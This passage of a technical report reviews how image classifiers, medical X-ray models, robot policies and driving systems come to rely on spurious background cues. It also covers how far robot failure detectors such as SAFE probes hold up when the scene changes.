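|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training set when computing average accuracy, so the average matches what an ordinary held-out sample would give.

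A standard image network, ResNet-50, learned to label every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. Its weighted average would be 95.0%, only 2.3 points below the network's, even with zero accuracy in two of the groups. The network's worst group was probably the waterbirds on land, by far the smallest group. If so, that group's 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a point. After one pass through the training data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, which is close to what the background alone would give.

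The cut edges around the pasted birds, or the extreme imbalance in the data, may have caused this result. The same paper found a larger gap in unedited photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the spurious attribute was gender. Average accuracy was 94.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed a blond man.

### Objects cut out of their scenes

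The correlation in Waterbirds is artificial. To find out how much correlation ordinary web photographs contain, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) took nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them to make ImageNet-9.

In the background-only versions, a black shape or a repeated strip of the surroundings replaced the object. Networks trained on these images chose the right class 40–50% of the time, both on other background-only images and on the original photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing. Some of this success came from the object's size, which the shape of the replaced area reveals. A network trained on objects without backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

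These results show that backgrounds carry information about the class, but a network trained on whole photographs might ignore it. To test this, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class and onto one from a randomly chosen class. Pasting damages both images in the same way, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the class information in the background.

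| Network and training data | Original photographs | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3, all of ImageNet | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, the nine classes only | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 14 points of accuracy when objects were pasted onto a different background of the right class, and only 6 more when the background's class was random. Without the same-class control, an experimenter would have attributed all 20 points to the background's class.

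The same architecture had less than half the gap when trained on all of ImageNet instead of the nine classes. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6–14 points with the broader training data and 13–22 points with the narrower. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the larger number of images nor the finer division into classes explained much of the difference.

They also found that more accurate networks depended less on the background, which counts against the worry that benchmark progress comes from better use of shortcuts. Of the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate had a gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate had a gap of 7.8, though a network of intermediate accuracy had the smallest gap. Over the same range, accuracy on background-only images rose from 15.7% to 20.6%. Better networks therefore extracted more from the background but were less easily misled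 by it, which is possible because a network that uses both the object and its surroundings can still rely on the object when the two conflict.

Averages over random backgrounds don't show the effect of the worst ones. A search for the most damaging background for each object found one that made the network choose the background's class for 87.5% of objects. Few of the original photographs had a background that misled the network in this way. More often, the network needed the background to get the answer right, as it did for about 35% of the images. For a hazard detector, a background that fails to support the alarm may therefore be a bigger practical danger than one that suggests safety.

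### A copyright tag and a blue border

The ImageNet-9 experimenters knew which cue to test. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), describes cues that had gone unnoticed in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to count, famous around 1900.

The authors compared a pretrained deep network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image by the statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. To find out why, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a classifier's output and divides that output among the pixels. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the relevant pixels in some horse images lay in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the photograph's source.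 About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program had collected the photographs from Flickr, and that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark.

A heatmap only suggests a cause, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the images. Cutting off the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for a horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from car to horse. The test score had not revealed this reliance on the tag because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

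The deep network ignored the tag and relied on the horse and its rider, but for aeroplanes it used a different shortcut, the padding at the image borders. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded them, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain sky blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut. The authors found it only when they used a program to group similar heatmaps, which made an unusual strategy appear as a separate cluster. Robot software also crops, resizes and pads camera images, so engineers can add a spurious feature after recording.

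### Chest X-rays

Medical screening is closer to hazard detection than animal or object recognition is, because in both, a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from both and from a third system in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

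The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 0.931 is also misleading. The same network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, and the pooled score was higher than either because telling the hospitals apart could also raise it. About 91% of the pneumonia images and only 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai, so ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

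A network could certainly have obtained that information from the images. One that the authors trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Networks could also identify the department within a hospital, and departments differ in how ill their patients are.

Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem by drawing training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with the same overall amount of pneumonia. When the two systems had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one system had roughly ten times the other's rate, the internal score rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the sampling changed the correlation while keeping the hospitals the same. They say they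 could not fully assess what other hospital-specific factors contributed.

Networks trained at only one hospital also gave mixed results. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, but its 0.756 in Indiana was not reliably different from its score at Mount Sinai. Overall, three of five comparisons showed a significant loss.

AUROC may also understate how much performance would suffer in use. The researchers chose a new threshold for each test set to give 95% recall, but a hospital installing the detector would normally keep the threshold that came with it. Because the predicted risks were poorly calibrated across hospitals, that threshold could produce a very different recall.

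The pandemic led to a rush of similar detectors. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent systems that appeared accurate and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had assembled the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They also warn that a test on outside data isn't enough to show that a system relies on pathology, because the detector will also pass at an outside hospital whose data has the same spurious correlation.

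Careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained classifiers that could each respond to only one candidate cue, such as image sharpness, and tested whether they could separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. The classifiers succeeded on COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, using either sharpness or contrast, but failed on three datasets curated by medical professionals. This rules out only the cues tested, but it suggests that a shortcut found in one dataset need not be inherent to the task.

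### The husky and the tank

Two popular examples of spurious cues are weaker evidence than the studies above. In one, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a method for explaining individual predictions by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The classifier was real, but the researchers had biased it on purpose to test whether people would notice the fault. Almost all of their subjects did once they had seen the explanations. The experiment is evidence about explanations, but it does not measure how often a classifier picks up such a cue by accident.

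The other example is a military network that supposedly learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which contradict each other. Depending on the version, the network distinguishes cloudy from sunny days, morning from afternoon, or two differently developed rolls of film. The two classes are tanks and empty forest in some versions, and American and Russian tanks in others. Years of searching turned up no primary source, and the essay concludes that the event probably never happened. It traces the likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about a project whose researchers had built their dataset to avoid the problem. The essay accepts that dataset bias is real but argues that the story exaggerates it. The pneumonia study makes the same point with published data,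 so there is little reason to repeat the legend.

### Large pretrained models

Current hazard detectors often build on networks pretrained on very large collections of images, sometimes paired with text. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 pretrained models, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. They ordered the combinations by how similar the pasted object's class was to the erased object's class, using the average of ten image classifiers' internal measures of similarity.

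Accuracy fell in all 35 models as the object and the scene became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related combinations. CLIP followed the same pattern, so learning from captions had not removed the dependence on the scene. Given only the background, six representative models chose the exact class of the missing object for 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

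Other results in the paper suggest a weaker dependence on background. The models' accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on a plain or noisy background, with no natural scene, than for the original photographs, so most of their accuracy came from the object. CLIP was among the models that scored lower on background-only images. For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. This happened more often in human-made settings than in nature, which may be encouraging for the use of robots in kitchens, though Bersch and colleagues don't explain the difference. The steady decline in accuracy also depends on how relatedness is measured, since the curves had other shapes when they used distances based on language or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words.

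One vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, made errors in which many patches supported the correct object but the final answer did not. A simple procedure that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. A hazard detector that reads a model's internal features might therefore recover evidence missing from the model's output. But in most of the additional errors on unrelated backgrounds, few patches supported the correct object.

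The benchmark tests recognition of familiar object classes, so it doesn't measure how a multimodal chat model would answer a question about a spill on an unfamiliar counter. General pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a detector built on it will ignore the background. The networks in the camera-trap, Waterbirds and pneumonia experiments all started from pretrained weights, and all did worse when the scene or the correlation changed.

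### When context is valid evidence

Using the background is arguably legitimate in some cases. Xiao and colleagues note that context may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. If the gripper hides the lentils, a bag lying on its side is good evidence of a spill, and a detector that ignored it would miss real hazards.

In the pneumonia data, the hospital was real evidence in this sense. The odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, so the same shadow on a lung could mean odds of pneumonia about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai. Some of that difference may come from differences in how the two systems labeled their images, but a classifier that ignored the hospital would have done worse on the pooled test set.

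But nobody uses the detector on the pooled test set. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know which patients there are ill, and knowing the hospital doesn't help because it is the same for all of them. Similarly, if a robot works in one kitchen and the table adds a fixed amount to every score, the table shifts all the scores together and doesn't help the detector separate failed lifts from good ones on that table. The position of the tilted bag can help, because it changes between attempts and affects whether the lentils fall out.

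Context is therefore valid evidence when it varies among the cases the detector must tell apart and its relation to the hazard holds where the detector is used. It stops being valid when the recording schedule created that relation, or when hazards are more or less common at the new site and nobody has adjusted the scores.

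## What has been shown in robots and automated vehicles?

The clearest robot experiments on spurious cues test policies, the networks that choose a robot's actions, rather than hazard detectors. The results are still relevant to detectors, because both kinds of network often learn from similar recordings and some detectors take the policy's activations as input. Reliance on a cue is also visible in the robot's actions. If a background is paired with one task in training, and the robot later performs that task when instructed to do another, the background has overridden the instruction. A drop in success after a change of scene is weaker evidence of reliance on a cue, since an unfamiliar image can make a robot miss its grasp for many other reasons.

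### A book pulled the wrong way

In the Bookshelf experiment, from *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm had to take a particular book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull was enough. If another book lay on top, the arm had to use a vertical pull so that the upper book stayed on the shelf. The policy had one camera and learned by imitating 120 demonstrations:

| | White background | Dark background |
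|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The two pulls are equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations on the white background show the horizontal one. A policy that chose based only on whether the upper book was present would pick the right pull in all 120 cases, and one that used only the background would pick it in 100.

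The experimenters tested the policy on the white background, with small changes in the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. It often pulled horizontally when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The *CUPID* method, which estimates how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's success, identified the horizontal pulls on the white background as harmful. A policy trained on the rebalanced data succeeded in 84% of 25 attempts. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27–63% and 65–94%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

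The experiment comes close to showing that a real robot learned a spurious feature. But removing horizontal pulls also made vertical ones more common overall, which could have helped on any background. Tests on the dark background, including some with a book standing alone, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

One of the rival methods in the comparison resembles a hazard detector. It trains a classifier to distinguish states in failed attempts from those in successful ones, then discards demonstrations that look like failures. The classifier appears to have associated failure with the upper book. Every test attempt had a white background, so the upper book could separate failures from successes but the background could not. The classifier may well have predicted this policy's failures accurately, but it misidentified their cause, and *CUPID* warns that using it to discard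 demonstrations would strengthen the original correlation. A hazard detector trained on the same attempts might also keep flagging every stacked book after the engineers had repaired the policy.

### Camera positions and instructions

Xing and colleagues also tested how policies behave when a cue conflicts with an instruction. They fine-tuned π0, a VLA policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on two batches of recordings from a real arm. Camera A filmed the arm following one instruction in the first batch, and camera B filmed it following a different instruction in the second. The researchers then paired each instruction with the other camera.

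The policy succeeded in only 20% of the swapped attempts. Human assessors gave it a score of 0.6 for doing the task that went with the camera position. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, so that the two batches shared an instruction. The score fell to zero and success rose to 75%. The extra demonstrations also gave the policy more practice, but more practice alone would not obviously stop it from doing the wrong task. The experiment therefore demonstrates a learned spurious feature, although the feature is the viewpoint rather than the background.

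The same thing seems to happen after large-scale training. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, but all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The spoon task occurs in one part of the training collection and the Coke task only in another, so the policies may have identified the part by its appearance and ignored the instruction. The researchers say they did not pinpoint which correlations such policies exploit.

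They also found that more variety can make matters worse. In simulation, they raised the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on swapped combinations fell to zero for MiniVLA, a smaller VLA policy. Staging each kind of spill at its own table would be the same mistake in the lentil kitchen. The recordings would look more varied, but a detector could identify the kind of spill from the table alone.

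### Background colour and a blue towel

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, applied the same kind of test to the background. A simulated two-armed robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, as instructed. In training, the background was always brown for placements on the left and white for placements on the right. Each model learned from 200 demonstrations of each task. The next table gives average results over three training runs, each with 40 swapped trials.

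| Policy | Success, training pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Followed the background, swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |

Four of the five models chose the side that matched the background in every swapped trial. The fifth, SmolVLA, almost never succeeded on swapped pairs either, but it never attempted the task that matched the background. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

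Gerigk and colleagues then trained two of these models on a physical robot that placed a cup to the left or right. In the first condition, only the cup's colour correlated with the task. In the second, a blue towel also lay in the background of every left-hand demonstration. The SmolVLA variant built on the older vision-language model followed the colour cue in 17.5% of 40 swapped trials. When the towel was added, it followed the cues in all of the swapped trials and had a 100% success rate on the training pairs. The standard SmolVLA's rate of following the cues in swapped trials rose from 0% to 27.5%. The researchers never tested the towel as the only cue. They also trained each model only once per condition, so the percentages could shift with another run, though a change from 17.5% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance in training.

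The five models in the simulation learned from the same demonstrations but behaved differently, so the dataset alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. The quality of the underlying vision-language model didn't predict the behavior either. When Gerigk and colleagues compared models on tasks with swapped camera positions, the model with the best average benchmark results produced a policy that often followed the cue.

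To see where the cue enters, they defined an "action margin". Let h be the average activation from which the policy computes its action in a swapped case. Let c_task be the typical value of h in training for the task that the instruction names, and c_cue its typical value for the task that goes with the visible cue. The margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin is −1 when h coincides with c_task and +1 when h coincides with c_cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setting, the margin on the first frame was strongly correlated with how often the robot followed the cue (rank correlation 0.83). The researchers then cut the link between the image and the action computation at one layer at a time. Cutting it in the early layers moved the margin away from the cue, so image information was pushing the action towards the shortcut. In SmolVLA, later layers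 used the instruction to counteract this push. In models prone to the shortcut, that correction was weak or pushed the action further towards the cue.

Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that made most of the policies follow the instruction, but a linear classifier could still predict from the image features which task the visual cue went with. So a policy can stop acting on a cue that its features still encode. A failure probe that reads these features could learn to rely on the cue if the cue was correlated with failure in the probe's training data.

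### Changed lighting and backgrounds in simulation

Robots in use will mostly meet scenes that differ from their training scenes without any cue having been deliberately swapped. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* how several VLA policies perform on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the appearance of simulated tabletop tasks. None of the five policies below had extra training on the altered scenes.

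| Policy | Original scenes | Changed lighting | Changed background | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 43.7% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 45.7% | 58.6% | 2.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 10.4% |

Success on the original scenes poorly predicts success when the scenes change. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT succeed about equally often on the original scenes, but a new background lowers UniVLA's success rate by 14.5 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 1.7. OpenVLA and WorldVLA also have similar success rates on the original scenes, but one is far more sensitive to lighting and the other is more sensitive to the background.

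Learned spurious features could explain these losses, but the losses do not prove that the policies learned any, because a policy without them could also fail. When the camera moves, the same gripper position corresponds to different pixels, so a policy that relied only on the cup and the gripper could still reach for the wrong place. New lighting can also hide an edge that the policy has good reason to use.

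Kim and colleagues ran a separate test that can distinguish shortcut use from other causes of failure. They trained a basic VLA policy on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. The policy never completed the task it was told to do, and it scored 0.73 for doing a task from the group it had been trained on from the viewpoint shown. Some of the remaining failures may have been unrelated to the shortcut.

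On the benchmark, OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 23.5% to 91.9% when the lighting changed. Whatever the cause, a scene change that may weaken a hazard detector can also multiply the failures it has to catch.

### When extra information misleads a driver

A spurious cue can also come from the robot's own behaviour. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a car that learns to drive by copying a person. The camera records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the driver is almost always braking when the light is on, so a network can match the driver's actions well by braking when the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so it can't trigger the braking. A second network with the dashboard masked drives better, although it has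 less information.

The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same problem by adding the previous action to the input of several standard control tasks. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small symbol, and they trained otherwise identical networks with and without it. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. In Pong, the network with the symbol had the lower error on those recordings but scored worse when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. Since the networks differed only in whether they received this information, the experiment shows that it caused the worse performance.

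The driving evidence is less direct. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and co-workers from a near-photorealistic driving game, where some networks also received the car's recent path. Those networks predicted the expert's actions better than networks without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but covered about half the distance, 145 against 269. They also needed more human interventions, 2.9 on average against 1.3, and had more collisions, 6.5 (±5.7) against 3.4 (±2.6), though the spread in collisions is wide. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that a learned confusion of cause and effect is common in realistic settings. It is safer to call the results compatible with such confusion, because they show that the path information made driving worse but not that the networks were copying past actions.

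The problem does not show up in held-out recordings because they show only the expert acting. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next, and the link between cue and action in the recordings no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by intervening. For example, switching the brake light on by hand would not make the human driver brake, so the light is not a cause of braking.

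The same feedback affects a hazard detector that can stop the robot. If the lentil detector has learned to treat a stopped arm as a sign of a spill, one false alarm will stop the arm, and the stopped arm will then keep the alarm on.

### Roads and pavements without cars

Automated vehicles rely on networks that label every pixel of a camera image with a category such as road, pavement or car. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how much one such network, UperNet, depends on other objects in the scene. They erased one object at a time, filled the hole with plausible texture, and checked whether the labels elsewhere changed. They scored the labels by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1.

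Erasing a car appreciably changed the score for the road in 21% of images and the score for the pavement in 22%. In one image the network marked a pavement where there was none. Erasing most other kinds of object had little effect, which makes it less likely that the filled-in patches caused the errors by looking odd. The network had apparently learned to use cars to tell road from pavement.

Unedited photographs point the same way:

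| Network | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Pavement, with cars | Pavement, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with objects erased | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The gap between photographs with and without cars overstates the dependence on cars, because streets without cars may differ in other ways, such as having an unmarked edge or an unusual surface. The second row supports this. Training with erased objects reduced the share of road images affected by erasing another object from 21% to 9%, but raised the road score in photographs without cars by only 0.04. Either most of the gap has another cause, or the network learned only part of what it needed from the erasures.

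The erasure test shows that a general-purpose network trained on a broad collection of everyday scenes learned to depend on context. Shetty and colleagues say that such a dependence could be catastrophic in a self-driving car, but they did not test one. A car's software can also draw on maps, other sensors and earlier frames.

Their results for whole-image classifiers show that a good score on a standard metric can hide the problem. A classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88. Yet in more than 90% of the images that contained a mouse, the classifier's score was higher when the mouse was erased than when some other object was erased instead. The classifier was probably relying heavily on a keyboard or monitor.

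### Flashing lights at night

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with flashing emergency lights using the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and six other commercial driver-assistance cameras, then ran four published object detectors on the video.

The detectors' confidence that the Tesla footage showed a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it sometimes fell below 0.4. In two frames chosen for comparison, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. A system that ignores detections below a threshold would miss the car in the second frame.

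In a recording with blue lights, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps in a laboratory measured the same frequency, which links the swings to the lamps. Darkness made the effect much stronger. In videos filmed as evening fell, the lowest confidence of one detector was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to lens flare, in which light scatters inside the camera and changes the car's colours in the image. In this report's terms, the case is a changed scene, because a familiar object appears under unfamiliar lighting. The mechanism differs from a spurious feature, since nothing in the experiments indicates that the detectors had learned to associate flashing lights with an empty road. The researchers found few images of emergency lights at night in existing driving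 datasets, so they made their own for training.

The link to the crashes is even less certain. The researchers had no access to the detectors inside a Tesla and warn that the real causes may differ from what they found. They also note that driver distraction has been identified as a primary cause. The detectors' confidence recovers between flashes, so the effect on braking depends on how a car's software combines successive frames. Three published tracking programs, which link detections over time, did not make up for the losses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to emergency lights in some circumstances, but this does not establish why they did so.

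### The Tempe crash

Investigators can seldom rerun a crash with a different background, so official records are much better evidence of what a vehicle did than of which features its network relied on.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car carried a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and its software combined their data (KPBS, 2019).

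According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it. In between, it changed its classification of her several times and so could not predict her path. The NTSB found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was.

The record describes that omission as a gap in the design and gives no sign that a classifier had learned from data to associate pedestrians with crosswalks. It still looks like reliance on a spurious feature, because pedestrians and crosswalks go together in ordinary traffic, and a system that needs the crosswalk will fail when a person appears without one. The unstable classification is a better candidate for a learned fault. A network that depended on context might well keep changing its classification of a person pushing a bicycle across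 an open lane at night, but so might one that used only her shape, since a person and a bicycle together make an unusual outline. A learned spurious feature is therefore compatible with this part of the record, though the record does not give it as the explanation.

Other failures also contributed to the crash. The braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, and the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own account of a replay, and the changes were extensive, so it doesn't show which fault mattered most.

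### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the technical analysis Cruise later published, the taxi pulled over when it should have stayed where it was because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The analysis did not trace this error to the background or any other spurious feature. The case is closer to a new kind of failure, because few training recordings would contain a person trapped under the car after being hit by another vehicle.

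NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to determine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond to it. Glare and fog can hide a pedestrian, so poor visibility could explain the crashes even if the software did not rely on spurious cues. A network that relied on background context might do worse in fog than one that did not, but NHTSA gave no evidence on whether this was so when it opened the investigation.

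In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. Such recalls identify unsafe behaviour and a software remedy, but Waymo did not attribute the behaviour to a learned visual cue in this one. A car can recognise a bus correctly and still drive past it if its rules for when to wait are wrong.

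## Does a failure detector survive a change of scene?

A failure detector usually keeps part of its ability when the background, lighting or camera changes. It is hard to say how much, because published tests are few and recent, and most change several things at once. Recall can also drop for reasons other than a spurious feature.

### Three ways to lose recall

Suppose the lentil robot moves to a kitchen with a marble counter, and its detector starts to miss spills. The detector may have relied on the dark table, which is no longer there. The marble may have lowered all the detector's scores, so the old alarm threshold is now too high. Or the arm may grasp the bag differently on marble and cause spills that are harder to see.

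The next table uses invented numbers. In the old kitchen, scores for safe lifts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for spills follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The alarm sounds when a score is above 1.28.

| | Recall | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old kitchen | 76% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Marble, every score 1 lower | 39% | 1% | 0.92 |
| Marble, only spill scores 1 lower | 39% | 10% | 0.76 |

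Recall falls equally in both marble rows. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores the old performance if every score has dropped, but no threshold can restore it if only the spill scores have dropped.

A spurious feature can produce either pattern. If all the old recordings were made at the dark table and its colour added a constant to every score, moving to marble lowers every score. If the recorded spills happened at the dark table and the safe lifts elsewhere, moving to marble lowers only the spill scores. So the background may be the cause even when a new threshold corrects for the drop, and that threshold will not work in a kitchen that has both surfaces. The last row would also fit an arm that has begun to spill a few lentils at a time.

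### SAFE probes in changed scenes

In the most detailed test so far, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained and calibrated SAFE probes, which read a policy's internal activations, on attempts in familiar "source" scenes. They then tested the probes in simulation on 2,406 attempts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark of altered tabletop scenes. On a real arm, the test attempts included clutter, distractor objects, changed lighting, new objects, new tasks and altered starting positions.

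The paper's own method, SAFECAST, keeps the SAFE probe but adds recordings from contrast sets. The experimenters made these sets by changing the scene, rewording the instruction or doing both, then running the policy again. They added some of the new recordings to the probe's training data and others to the calibration data used to set its threshold.

The next table compares the two methods. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The failure shares for the real arm are derived from the F1 scores of a detector that always predicts failure.

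| Policy | Attempts that failed | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, always predict failure | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 36% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 71% | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 58% | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 62% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST has the larger area in every row. The paper calls these areas ROC-AUC, but unlike the AUROC used so far, they cover only the part of the curve between the lowest and highest of nine calibration levels. The experimenters set the threshold at each level, with nominal false alarm rates from 10% to 90%, and each level gives one pair of recall and false alarm rate.

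The scores for random flagging and for a perfect detector therefore depend on the range of actual false alarm rates. If the rates ran from 10% to 90%, random flagging would score 0.40, not the usual 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 0.80. A detector that always predicts failure gets 0 in the paper's table because its nine points coincide, although its ordinary AUROC would be 0.5. Random flagging cannot score above 0.5 over any range, so the areas for OpenVLA and π0-FAST are better than chance. An area below 0.5 may or may not be better than chance, depending on the range.

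For π0 in simulation, the detector was fairly good despite the low areas. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that nearly all the probes had a recall of 1.0 at every calibration level. With recall fixed at 1, the area is the width of the range of false alarm rates. The F1 scores then imply that, at the 10% level, SAFE flagged about 27% of the successful attempts and SAFECAST about 13%. The changed scenes seem to have caused false alarms but hardly any missed failures, and SAFECAST removed about half of the false alarms.

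The results for π0 on the real arm are much worse. Always predicting failure would give an F1 of 0.73 there, and neither method reached that at any of the nine levels. Such a detector would be useless because it would stop every attempt, but the comparison gives an idea of how many failures the probes missed. At the 10% level, SAFE had an F1 of 0.17, which implies a recall of roughly 10%, and SAFECAST had an F1 of 0.30, which implies roughly 20%. Calculations from the F1 scores and areas at each level put both probes close to random flagging on this robot, though these are approximate because the published figures are averages over 30 random seeds.

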